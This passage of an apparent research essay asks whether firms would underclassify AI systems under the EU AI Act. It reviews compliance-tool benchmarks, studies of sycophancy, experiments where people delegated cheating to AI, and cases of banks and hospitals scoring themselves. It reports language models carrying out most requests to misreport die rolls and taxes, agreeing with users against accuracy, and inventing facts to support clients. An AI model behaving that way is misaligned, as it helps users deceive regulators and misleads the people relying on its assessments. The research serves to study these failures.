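*T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (Laabs, 2026) tested an engine with 14 fixed rules, and almost all its errors were in the opposite direction. Each rule has several conditions. The employment rule, for example, requires an employment context, a recruitment or promotion purpose, and an automated decision. Each condition gets a score between 0 and 1 for how certain it is that the condition holds. The engine combines the scores, and the rule applies if the result is above 0.5.

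Laabs compared three ways of combining them. Take software that monitors exams while a human assigns the grades, with scores of 0.92 for an education context, 0.58 for determining access and 0.63 for affecting someone's path in life:

- multiplying the scores gives 0.92 × 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.34
- adding them and subtracting 2 (one less than the number of conditions) gives 0.13
- taking the lowest gives 0.58

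Only the lowest-score method classifies the software as high-risk. Laabs considers this classification correct because the software's warnings influence the grades, regardless of who signs them.

The choice of method can decide a firm's class. If a firm scores each of three conditions at 0.79, multiplying the scores gives 0.49 and the rule doesn't apply, even though the firm thinks each condition probably holds. It would be hard to detect a firm lowering a score by a few hundredths.

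On 1,035 cases, the lowest-score method was right 84.5 per cent of the time, placing 152 systems too low and raising eight false alarms. Multiplying the scores placed 195 systems too low and adding them placed 223 too low, both without false alarms. Laabs points out that the absence of false alarms follows from the design, since a rule that requires every condition will usually not be met when one is doubtful. All three methods were right more than 96 per cent of the time on clear cases, but only 55 to 57 per cent of the time when at least one condition had a middling or low score.

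Laabs examined the systems that had been classified too low, apparently in a smaller run of 73 cases, and found that most were advisory tools with a person in charge, which had a low score for "automated decision". The founders' ranking tool is one of these. Even if it scored 0.95 for both employment and recruitment, a score of 0.3 for automated decision would keep it out of the high-risk class under all three methods. But the Act's list covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, with no condition about who takes the final decision. The founders could answer honestly and the engine would still wrongly clear their tool, because the error is in the engine's rules, and improving the arithmetic won't remove it.

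Laabs's company built the engine, and Laabs also decided which classes counted as correct, without independent legal review. The tests used curated cases rather than real product documents. The 84.5 per cent score therefore measures how closely the engine matches Laabs's own judgement, and the direction of the errors is more informative than their number.

In the two machine tests, one tool tended to rate systems' risk too high and the other too low. A firm that tried both tools and kept the report it preferred would usually keep the second tool's.

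### Do newer models do better?

The classification system in the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* ran on mistral-small3.2, a medium-sized model well behind the best available in 2026. The paper presents the test as a demonstration of its data and suggests larger models as an obvious improvement. A current frontier model would very likely classify the same descriptions better.

The most recent evidence concerns a related task, answering questions about the Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five specialised assistants between May and August 2026, four from companies and one from a university. It also tested three general-purpose systems for comparison, two of them based on OpenAI's gpt-5.5. Experts wrote 110 questions with a checklist for each answer, and a language model marked the answers against the checklists.

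gpt-5.5 with a plain web search satisfied 94.4 per cent of the checklist points. The best specialised assistant, from Pharos Labs, satisfied 95.4 per cent, and the worst 71.5 per cent. Only two of the five specialised assistants beat all three general systems on an overall score that also counted citations, brevity and speed. A small firm might therefore do as well with an ordinary chatbot as with a compliance product, and better than with some.

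The same marking model also judged whether each answer was professional and clear, and 99.2 per cent of its judgements were favourable. The assistant that failed more than a quarter of the checklist points still passed on tone at least 97 per cent of the time, so it would be hard to tell from tone which product was the bad one.

The ranking comes with caveats. The company regenold ran and paid for the challenge, and only five of the roughly 50 organisations it contacted agreed to enter. Entrants could ask for anonymity after seeing their results, and two are anonymous.

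The questions that the systems failed most often concern the Article 6(3) exemption. One asks whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. The checklist requires a clear "no", and the marker gave a fail in 45 of 48 judgements, typically because the assistant had answered "not necessarily". That answer is the safer reading of the law, because a system that structures information about job applicants is still high-risk if it profiles them. A vendor that tuned its assistant to this checklist would train it to omit the warning that the founders most need. Virgolin and colleagues accept that the requirement for a clear "no" may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

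### Tests of conformity

Several well-known tests of AI Act tools use systems that are already high-risk and check how well the tools judge whether the systems' documents show that they meet the requirements. These tests don't involve classification, so good results are a poor guide to whether a tool can place a product in the right class. They do show how language models behave when a firm's own documents are the only evidence.

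For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had gpt-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards various breaches. Six people with legal training then rated the probability of compliance from 1 to 5, with three people rating each excerpt. The raters often disagreed. For example, one excerpt about credit scoring got a 1 and two 5s.

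Ten models from 2025 and earlier rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the closest to the experts, coming within a point of their median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. o3 mini was the furthest from them. It rated 54.2 per cent of excerpts higher than the median expert did and 1.7 per cent lower, although the instructions were meant to discourage flattery.

On average, five of the ten models were more lenient than the experts, and the other five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were slightly stricter. The average gap between o3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost a point on the five-point scale, so a firm could get a noticeably more lenient report just by choosing its model. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its ratings agreed less well with the experts' on every other measure.

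*Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025) tested three tools for finding gaps in the documentation the Act requires. The researchers turned a draft of the Act's documentation requirements into 65 questions, such as whether the documents contain installation instructions. They then wrote incomplete first drafts of the documents for two systems based on real open-source software, one for approving credit and one for predicting medical costs. The tools were ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, and DoXpert, which retrieves relevant passages before using ChatGPT to phrase an answer.

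Here precision and recall need careful reading, because the paper calculates them for the items that *are* present. ChatGPT 3.5 gets a recall of 100 per cent on that basis, for the simple reason that it said nearly everything was there. Working back from the rates gives the numbers an inspector would want, for both drafts together:

| Tool | Gaps missed, out of 67 | False alarms, out of 63 items present | Accuracy on the two drafts |
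|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 66 | 0 | 48 and 51 per cent |
| ChatGPT 4 | 9 | 30 | 69 and 71 per cent |
| DoXpert | 19 | 4 | 82 and 83 per cent |

Sovrano and colleagues conclude that DoXpert is the best of the three tools. It is the most accurate, but it missed twice as many gaps as ChatGPT 4. They also write, with examples, that both versions of ChatGPT tend to overestimate compliance, but by their counts ChatGPT 4 tends to underestimate it. Which tool is better depends on whether missed gaps or false alarms matter more, and a firm paying by the hour to fix documents could reasonably disagree about that with an authority protecting loan applicants.

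The researchers filled in the gaps with DoXpert's help and gave the finished documents to three legal experts. By then most items were present, so a tool that answered "yes" to every question would have matched the experts' majority on 94 per cent of the credit system's items and 82 per cent of the medical system's. DoXpert scored 97 and 85 per cent, only three points higher in each case. A tool tested only on good documentation may be unable to identify bad documentation, even if its accuracy score is high.

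### Nobody was asked to want a low class

Language models, rather than people with a stake in the result, generated the test cases in *AIReg-Bench* and the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. The employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study were closer to the founders' position. The first 11 classified systems from their own work, and some may well have hoped for a low class, but the researchers did not set out to measure this or reward anyone for a low classification. In the second phase, each person could submit only one classification, so the study could not have detected people resubmitting to get the result they wanted.

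Virgolin and colleagues put some pressure on their assistants in the harder version of their test, where a simulated user responded to each answer by saying that it might contain hallucinations and asking the assistant to think again. The best assistants' scores hardly changed, and one of the weaker general-purpose systems improved by five points overall, apparently because it corrected itself on the second attempt. But this user had no preferred answer. A founder would be more likely to write, "A recruiter makes the final decision, so surely this is only preparatory?" That question suggests a conclusion and offers a plausible reason for it, and language models have a known tendency to agree with their users.

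Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a good assessment from a model. Testing this for classification wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give two groups the same ranking tool to describe, pay one group a bonus for a "not high-risk" result, and let both revise their descriptions as often as they liked.

Until someone does, the accuracy figures are relevant only to the honest firms in the earlier calculation, not the motivated ones. For honest firms using a tool, the calculation used an assumed miss rate of 12 per cent of high-risk systems. The retrieval system also missed 12 per cent (10 of 86), but the match is a coincidence, and the test cases were easier than real ones. The assumed rate for motivated firms was 80 per cent, and none of these tests measured a rate that could replace it.

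## Do people cheat more when a machine does the task for them?

Nobody in the accuracy tests had a reason to want a low risk class. Dishonesty researchers have come closer to the founders' situation by paying people more for a false report and letting a machine make it for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 such experiments.

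### The die and the dial

Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so someone who reported honestly earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, some of the 597 participants made the reports themselves. The rest had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

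| Who made the reports | What a participant had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a false number | About 95 per cent |
| A program that followed the participant's rules | Write a false rule, such as "if the die shows 3, report 6" | About 75 per cent |
| A program that learned from examples | Choose a set of examples in which the reports were higher than the rolls | About 50 per cent |
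| A program with a general goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" and towards "maximize profit" | About 15 per cent |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as liars. Someone who turns a dial never has to spell out the lie. Writing a false rule is about as explicit as giving a false report, so this doesn't explain the drop from 95 to 75 per cent, which the researchers had not expected. In a second study, 596 people could choose whether to delegate, while another 205 had to do the reporting themselves. About half of those with the choice delegated, whichever kind of program they were offered, and the honesty rates were much the same as in the first study.

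The 15 per cent figure depends partly on how the researchers defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and they counted only the one at the end as honest, so they classed a person who stopped one notch short as a partial cheat. Some of these people may have thought that any setting on offer was legitimate. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the average reported roll, so the order of the four conditions is more reliable than the exact percentages.

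A decision tree for classifying AI systems resembles the program with rules, because the founders of the sorting firm would have to click "No" in answer to the question of whether their software profiles people. Asking a language model to "write up why our tool is preparatory" is more like turning the dial.

### Instructions in plain words

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a human agent and one for a language model. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions were meant to ask for some cheating, which is similar to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. Some people only hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do the right thing, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

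People didn't ask the model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people cheat more through a machine than when they do the task themselves, but not that they cheat much more through a machine than through another person.

The human and machine agents differed much more. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for doing what the writer wanted. Across this task and a later one about tax, the human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, which in the die-roll task meant reporting ten sixes. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98 per cent of these requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent. Of the 390 writers, 55 had asked the machine for full cheating. Human agents who obeyed 40 per cent of those requests would have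 carried out 22, and a model that obeyed 98 per cent would have carried out 54. So replacing human agents with software can more than double the cheating even if nobody asks for more of it.

The tax task was closer to what firms do. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that 35 per cent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. They wanted the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent, a small difference but a statistically significant one. The models obeyed about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. (The researchers had to discard 257 participants for unusable instructions, mostly because they had misunderstood the task, so the remaining 695 may have been unusually attentive.)

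The same team tried three warnings to the models: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting. They put each one either in the system prompt, where a software vendor sets a model's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. The prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest under every warning, but in the die-roll task the other three still cheated most of the time unless the prohibition was at the end of the user's message.

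These models date from 2023 and 2024, so how often they obeyed is a poor guide to how often current models would. A more lasting weakness of the safeguard is that it depends on the model having accurate information. In the die-roll task, the model had the true result, so it could apply a rule against misreporting. A compliance assistant that reads "organises applications for review" can't tell that the software ranks people. If the description is false, the assistant can follow a rule against lying and still return the wrong class.

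People may also choose a tool for its leniency. In a supplementary experiment, participants chose a human or machine agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

Studies of generosity are more encouraging. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people responded to a language model's decision about as generously when someone had chosen to delegate it as when the model had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where players must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The same paper cites work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about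 three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. The Cohn result is probably more relevant, because classifying a product requires reporting facts truthfully, not sharing money.

### Choosing not to know

The founders may never ask the supermarket chain whether its recruiters read past the top of the list. Older experiments suggest that this kind of ignorance is common and convenient. They began with *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber), and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) gives the design and the numbers.

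One player chose between option A, which paid the chooser USD 6 and a stranger USD 1, and option B, which paid them USD 5 each. When choosers could see all the payments, 74 per cent took B. In another version, there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, so that A was better for both players. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent didn't, and 86 per cent of those took A. Among those who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, only 25 per cent took it. Together these rates imply that about 52 per cent would take A when it hurt the stranger, twice the rate under full information.

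*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the finding in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues) then combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others, and altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points.

Some people who avoid learning the consequences of their actions are not hypocrites. Spiekermann suggests that some people believe they are obliged to be fair only when they are sure of the consequences. A founder might think similarly about a product whose effects on applicants nobody has measured.

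People can also adopt a convenient view of the rule itself. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes and were paid at arbitrary rates that always favoured one of them. The better-paid person then divided the joint earnings and kept 59 per cent on average. The same people then divided money between two strangers in identical positions, with nothing to gain for themselves, and 39 per cent of those whose choices fitted the theory favoured the better-paid stranger. People in a control group, who had never divided money of their own, split it equally. Some of the first group seem to have come to believe in the rule that had benefited them.

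The legal term "preparatory" leaves a firm similar room to interpret the rule in its own favor. A compliance assistant can reduce ignorance by asking whether the software scores people, since a question on the screen is harder to overlook. It does less to stop a firm from choosing a convenient interpretation, especially if it lets the user decide what counts as preparatory.

### Letting someone else take the blame

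A firm that cites a software tool's classification might hope to share responsibility for it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how well this works between people. In groups of four, player A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. A could also let B choose. One of the other two players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group.

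When A chose the unfair split directly, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Players seemed to anticipate this, as 56 per cent of them delegated when somebody could punish, compared with only 17 per cent when nobody could. With punishment, delegating was also the most profitable choice for A, leaving an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly.

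In another version, A could delegate to a die but not to a person. A lost 2.98 points if the die produced the unfair split, compared with 4.64 if A chose it directly. Delegating to a device without intentions therefore still reduced A's loss, though by less than delegating to a person would have. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people could shift blame even to someone who had only unfair options.

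Nobody in these experiments delegated to software that gives reasons, and it is hard to guess whether people would treat it more like player B or more like the die. The EU Act keeps the provider responsible either way. But a supermarket deciding whether to cancel its contract might well blame the founders less if they had relied on an independent tool's verdict. It might be less forgiving if it knew that they could have rejected the verdict or run the tool again, because, unlike player A, they kept control after delegating.

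### Bias that survives a reward for accuracy

All these people could, in principle, have noticed what they were doing. Others favour the side they work for even while trying to be fair. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the other group. They also valued the disputed items more favourably, but not by a statistically significant amount.

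This put little pressure on the auditors, because there was no real client and nobody had to justify an answer. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form's title included "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment tested whether such people believe their own biased judgements. It used 112 members of the public, in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser to each. After giving their public advice, the advisers privately estimated the company's value and could earn USD 3 for coming within USD 3 million of an expert panel's figure of USD 14 million. On average, sellers' advisers valued the company at USD 17.6 million and buyers' advisers at USD 9.8 million. If they had known their public figures were slanted,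 they could have corrected them in private and been paid for it.

The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by USD 0.13 million, but their estimates were USD 4.2 million below the experts'. Advisers on a fixed fee also favoured their client, and paying advisers according to their client's result didn't significantly increase the bias in their private estimates. In a third experiment, getting to know the client personally didn't significantly increase it either.

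This is bad news for the idea that founders could classify their product fairly if they only tried harder. They have described it to investors and customers for months before anyone opens the legal questionnaire. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual version of this process "moral seduction": professionals with a conflict of interest often don't notice how far it has compromised them. (What happens when real clients pay real auditors is a separate body of evidence.)

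### Does the software take the user's side?

Language models tend to agree with the user even when doing so makes their answers less accurate, a bias called sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in which asking "Are you sure?" made chat models abandon a correct answer on 10 to 80 per cent of items, depending on the model and the wording.

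The usual explanation for why models agree with users is that developers train them on human ratings, and people prefer answers that agree with them. *PARROT* (2025) cites an analysis of about 15,000 comparisons in which matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6 per cent more likely to be chosen. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) attributes most of the effect to earlier stages of training. In one small model, SmolLM3, the share of replies that validated the person asking rose from 19 to 81 per cent after its developers trained it on example answers, then fell to 76 per cent after they trained it on preferences. A vendor that trains its assistant on examples of helpful compliance advice could therefore make it more agreeable without meaning to.

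The wording of a request can affect how readily a model agrees with the user. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 93 per cent of the time on the tested topics when the prompt set up a casual chat with a friend. The rate was 5 per cent with a neutral prompt and 2 per cent with one that asked for an expert's honest assessment. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. Opening with "We think our tool is preparatory" is therefore more likely to produce a sycophantic answer than asking "Is this tool preparatory?"

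The founders can sway an assistant without saying which answer they want. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested models on financial tasks and found that implied preferences distorted the answers more than open contradiction did. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often moved towards an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presented it as the user's own belief. When a source that looked reliable contradicted the user, the models more often followed the source. So a brochure that calls the product a "preparatory aid" could sway an assistant even if the founders upload it without comment, and a friendly lawyer's memo might sway it further.

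For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts turned 461 Chinese and American court cases into pairs of accounts, one of what the client believed and one of what the court found. Each model could interview a simulated client, who answered from the first account, for up to ten turns. It then wrote a legal memo, which other models marked against the second account. The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Its memos covered 84 per cent of the facts, but it asked only 58 per cent of the follow-up questions that the experts wanted. Models often accepted the client's theory and built a case for it. They also did worse with clients who were deferential or said little, which is how a founder without a lawyer might behave.

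*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) altered one step in each of 36 tax strategies so that the strategy would fail. The models invented facts that would let the strategies succeed, and they concluded that all 36 failed only after the researchers rewrote the steps to rule out those facts. A classification assistant with the same tendency might assume that a recruiter reads every application, because the exemption would then make sense.

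Models defer to some people more than others. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had models act as senior associates on an audit team and estimate items such as a company's allowance for unpaid bills. In one case the company had recorded USD 850,000, while the audit team expected about USD 1.9 to 2 million. Somebody then told the model, without new evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low. Most of the 12 model set-ups kept their estimate when the client's finance chief said this, but changed it when the partner in charge, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm did. A hint of a career reward made them less likely to change it, and their responses described the hint as a threat to their independence. Some changed their estimate only towards the more cautious figure.

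In one respect this is better than how human auditors behave, since client pressure does sway them. But it may not help with compliance assistants, because the founders can be both client and boss. An assistant may discount what the founders say about their product if the vendor's instructions cast it as an outside examiner, but may be less likely to do so if it is cast as a member of their compliance team, because the founders are then its superiors.

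The evidence on newer models is mixed. Wang cites studies in which larger models and models trained to reason resisted repeated pushback better. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found the opposite with misleading legal authority: gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, scored 13.4 per cent for resisting it, below the 20.3 per cent of a model about a fifteenth of its size. In *DLawBench*, OpenAI's models improved from 0.499 for GPT-5.2 to 0.562 for GPT-5.5, but the score covers legal reasoning in general, not only sycophancy. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

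A falling rate of changed answers can also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that a model changes its answer when the user's influence outweighs its confidence in that answer. A newer model may keep its answer on more questions because it knows more, while giving the user's opinion as much weight as before. Its knowledge would then help the founders least on a borderline exemption, where no model can be sure of the answer. If the founders' wording does affect the verdict, that is a further reason to expect result shopping to succeed more often than independent tries would.

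### From 60 cents to a product launch

A participant who lied about every roll gained 25 cents. A firm that misclassifies its system might save hundreds of thousands of euros, but it might also lose its main customer. The experiments can't show which would influence firms more, because they included no inspector and no later contract to lose. The size of the laboratory effects is therefore a poor guide to how much firms would cheat, although the auditors' results show that professional training doesn't remove the bias.

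The die-roll task also had a true answer that every participant knew, whereas legal classes are often arguable. This probably changes the machine's effect. Founders who can already tell themselves that "preparatory" is a fair description have less need for a dial that distances them from a false answer, so delegating might increase their dishonesty less than it did in the laboratory. However, the self-serving beliefs in Konow's and Moore's experiments depended on ambiguity, which is common when a firm classifies its own system.

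Firms have lawyers, who can refuse, as many of the human agents did, and who risk more than a 50-cent bonus if they comply. Lawyers can also help, as tax preparers seem to do on unclear items. A small firm that replaces its lawyer with an assistant loses both the help and the possible refusal. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. If the assistant saves prompts and an authority can obtain them, the firm would find it hard to explain one such as "make this sound preparatory".

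Several people usually take part in a firm's decision, and any of them might object. But Spiekermann argues that a biased belief is much easier to keep when everyone else shares it, and a start-up's staff all want the product to launch. Each person may also know only part of what happened. For example, an engineer tries three wordings in the questionnaire, a manager attaches the last report, and a founder signs the assessment without having seen the first two reports.

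## What happened when firms in other industries scored themselves with software?

The participants in the die-roll experiments had only cents at stake, and AI providers have not yet had to file a classification in the EU. Banks and American hospitals have been in something like the founders' position for much longer. They use software to produce a figure about their borrowers or patients, and the figure determines how much money they keep. Researchers have compared many of these figures with what happened afterwards. Home energy assessors and app developers do similar work, usually with less at stake.

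### Banks that rated their own borrowers

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the first international rules, agreed in Basel in 1988, a loan to a company normally required capital worth 8 per cent of the loan, however likely the company was to repay. Critics said this encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, which paid more interest but required no more capital.

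The replacement, Basel II, took effect in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines how German banks used it. A bank could use its own statistical models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and an official formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. For an unsecured loan of EUR 10 million to a company with a 0.38 per cent chance of default, the median in the sample, the formula required EUR 519,000 of capital. An estimate of 0.54 per cent raised the requirement to EUR 609,000.

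Many banks ran more than 100 of these models, with thousands of parameters. The main inputs were figures from borrowers' accounts, but a model could also include judgements, such as how well a company was managed. A loan officer could override a result that looked unreasonable. Supervisors examined each model before the bank could use it to set capital. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and had to test it against actual defaults every year. The EU AI Act sets no comparable requirements for compliance assistants.

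The approvals took years. In the meantime, a bank had some loans whose capital depended on its estimates and others that were still under the old fixed rule, and it reported estimates for both. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups at the 45 banks that had chosen the new system:

| Loans, 2008 to 2012 | Average estimated chance of default | Share that defaulted | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
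| The estimate did not affect capital | 2.62 per cent | 2.17 per cent | 7.9 per cent |
| The estimate set the capital | 1.76 per cent | 2.59 per cent | 8.8 per cent |

The banks' estimates were slightly too pessimistic when they had no effect on capital, but about a third too low when they did.

The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, where one bank had already moved its loan to the new system and the other was waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the same company's chance of default in the coming year. The estimates that set capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those from banks still waiting for approval.

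The interest rates suggest that the banks knew some loans were riskier than they had reported. They charged more for the loans they had reported as safer, even when lending to the same company in the same year. Supervisors could not see these rates, and the researchers had to work them out from repayment patterns and company accounts. The founders' brochure could provide similar evidence in an investigation of their sorter, because they wrote it for customers and had no reason to understate what the product does.

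### How the estimates became too low

Behn and colleagues found that the error came mainly from new loans. Banks' estimates of 2009 defaults were too low by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. They found no sign that banks cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a loan moved to the new system, which supervisors would probably have noticed, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. One possible reason for the error on new loans is that loan officers stopped recording their doubts about a borrower's management, because this now cost the bank money.

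The researchers also describe a more innocent mechanism. Suppose five banks assess a company honestly and one is too optimistic. That bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so only its estimate reaches the register. In the same way, result shopping could skew the reports that AI providers file, even if every vendor built its tool in good faith.

By a rough calculation, if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another EUR 34.7 billion in capital, 76 per cent more than the rules required them to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. The figure probably overstates the bias because it comes from sorting loans by their reported risk. Even an unbiased model makes mistakes in both directions, and the loans whose risk it underestimates tend to fall in the quarter with the lowest estimates, which accounts for EUR 24.4 billion of the total. The comparison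 of the same company at two banks does not have this problem.

The new system was expensive to run, so only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted it. These were mostly large banks, and they increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the rest. A provider that underclassifies its product might likewise take customers from a competitor that accepted the high-risk duties, which would give the competitor a reason to reconsider accepting them.

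### Banks that shared a loan

Several banks often share a large American loan, so Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, could compare what 15 banks reported about the same loans between 2010 and 2013. They used the median estimate for each loan as a benchmark and checked which banks' estimates were usually below it.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Their risk estimates were as much as one percentage point lower than those of banks with plenty of capital, in a sample where the median estimate was 0.7 per cent. For a typical loan, this difference could change the required capital by about a third.

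The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself as its capital changed, which suggests that the cause wasn't just that banks with little capital are bolder and sincerely see less risk. The pattern was also concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Similarly, the German study found that banks underreported risk less for the very few companies with an outside agency's rating, which a supervisor could have compared with the bank's estimate.

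The official formula rises steeply at low default risks and then flattens. Behn and colleagues argue that banks therefore gain most by lowering their estimates for safe borrowers, and they find the most underreporting there. Plosser and Santos argue from the same curve that banks have to lower their estimates for risky borrowers further to get the same saving, and they find more underreporting for those borrowers. Because the curve can explain either result, it isn't much of a test of the banks' motives. Both studies also found that underreporting was linked to scarce capital, which is better evidence.

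Disagreement alone does not show that anyone is biased. An earlier study from the Federal Reserve Board found that nine banks differed substantially in their estimates for shared loans, but only a few were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, connects such differences to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. An authority that finds two similar AI products in different classes should therefore be slow to suspect the firm that chose the lower class. A firm that chooses the lower class every time the rules are unclear would deserve more attention.

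### How later rules limited the models

Regulators kept the models but restricted what a bank could gain from them. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, agreed three main changes. It raised the minimum default estimate that a bank may enter, gave banks more detailed instructions on how to make estimates, and set an "output floor". Under the floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which are used to set its capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. The European Central Bank also began reviewing the models already in use, with more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

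Supervisors had approved every German model in the study, but the estimates were still too low. Behn and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for supervisors to write the models themselves, as some people would prefer, because banks would still have a reason to adapt their behaviour to the model. The same doubt applies to the European Commission's checker.

The AI Act's profiling rule resembles the output floor in that it limits what a provider can gain by arguing. But the floor is harder to avoid, because a bank can hardly dispute the size of a loan, while a provider may dispute that its software profiles anyone.

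### Hospitals and the more severe diagnosis

American hospitals have the opposite incentive from banks, because they earn more when they assess a patient's condition as more serious. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays a hospital according to the group each patient is placed in. *Does the Adoption of EMR Systems Inflate Medicare Reimbursements?*, by Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, reports that the average payment for chronic lung disease in 2012 was USD 4,865 for a patient without complications and about USD 7,900 for one with a major complication. Choosing a more severe code than the patient's condition supports is called upcoding.

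The study looked at computerised order entry software, which doctors use to record treatments and patient details. Carlson School of Management's *Audit helps curb misuse of hospital patient record systems* explains how the software can inflate a diagnosis. A doctor treating tuberculosis opens a template that also lists heart disease, because the two often occur together. If the doctor doesn't delete the heart disease, the patient looks sicker on paper and the hospital earns more, and the record is the same whether the doctor forgot or left it in on purpose.

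Ganju and colleagues followed 2,320 hospitals from 2004 to 2012, using an index of how complicated each hospital's Medicare patients were. The index averaged about 1.40 and rose by 0.004, or roughly 0.3 per cent, after a hospital adopted the system. The increase was larger in for-profit hospitals.

The researchers found no sign that neighbouring hospitals were left with healthier patients, as would be expected if sicker patients had moved to hospitals with better technology. They also found no increase when hospitals adopted a system that only stored data and had no templates to fill in.

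An increase of 0.3 per cent comes to about USD 34 per hospital stay, or USD 380 million a year for Medicare as a whole. The published version, *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* (Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, 2022), used different data and put the cost at USD 1 billion a year. The same researchers produced both estimates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The two versions also differ on whether audits helped. Medicare began a programme of recovery audits in a few states in 2005 and extended it to the whole country in 2010. It pays private contractors 9 to 12.5 per cent of the improper payments they identify. In the earlier version, hospitals reported less complicated patients once they could be audited, but the software's effect was no smaller. In the published version, the audits did reduce that effect, especially where the auditors had learned to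 recognise default templates and copied records.

This last finding is useful for AI authorities. A classification report may be convincing when read alone, but an inspector who sees the same paragraph about human review in 40 firms' files will start asking how those firms' recruiters actually work.

### Studies that found no inflation

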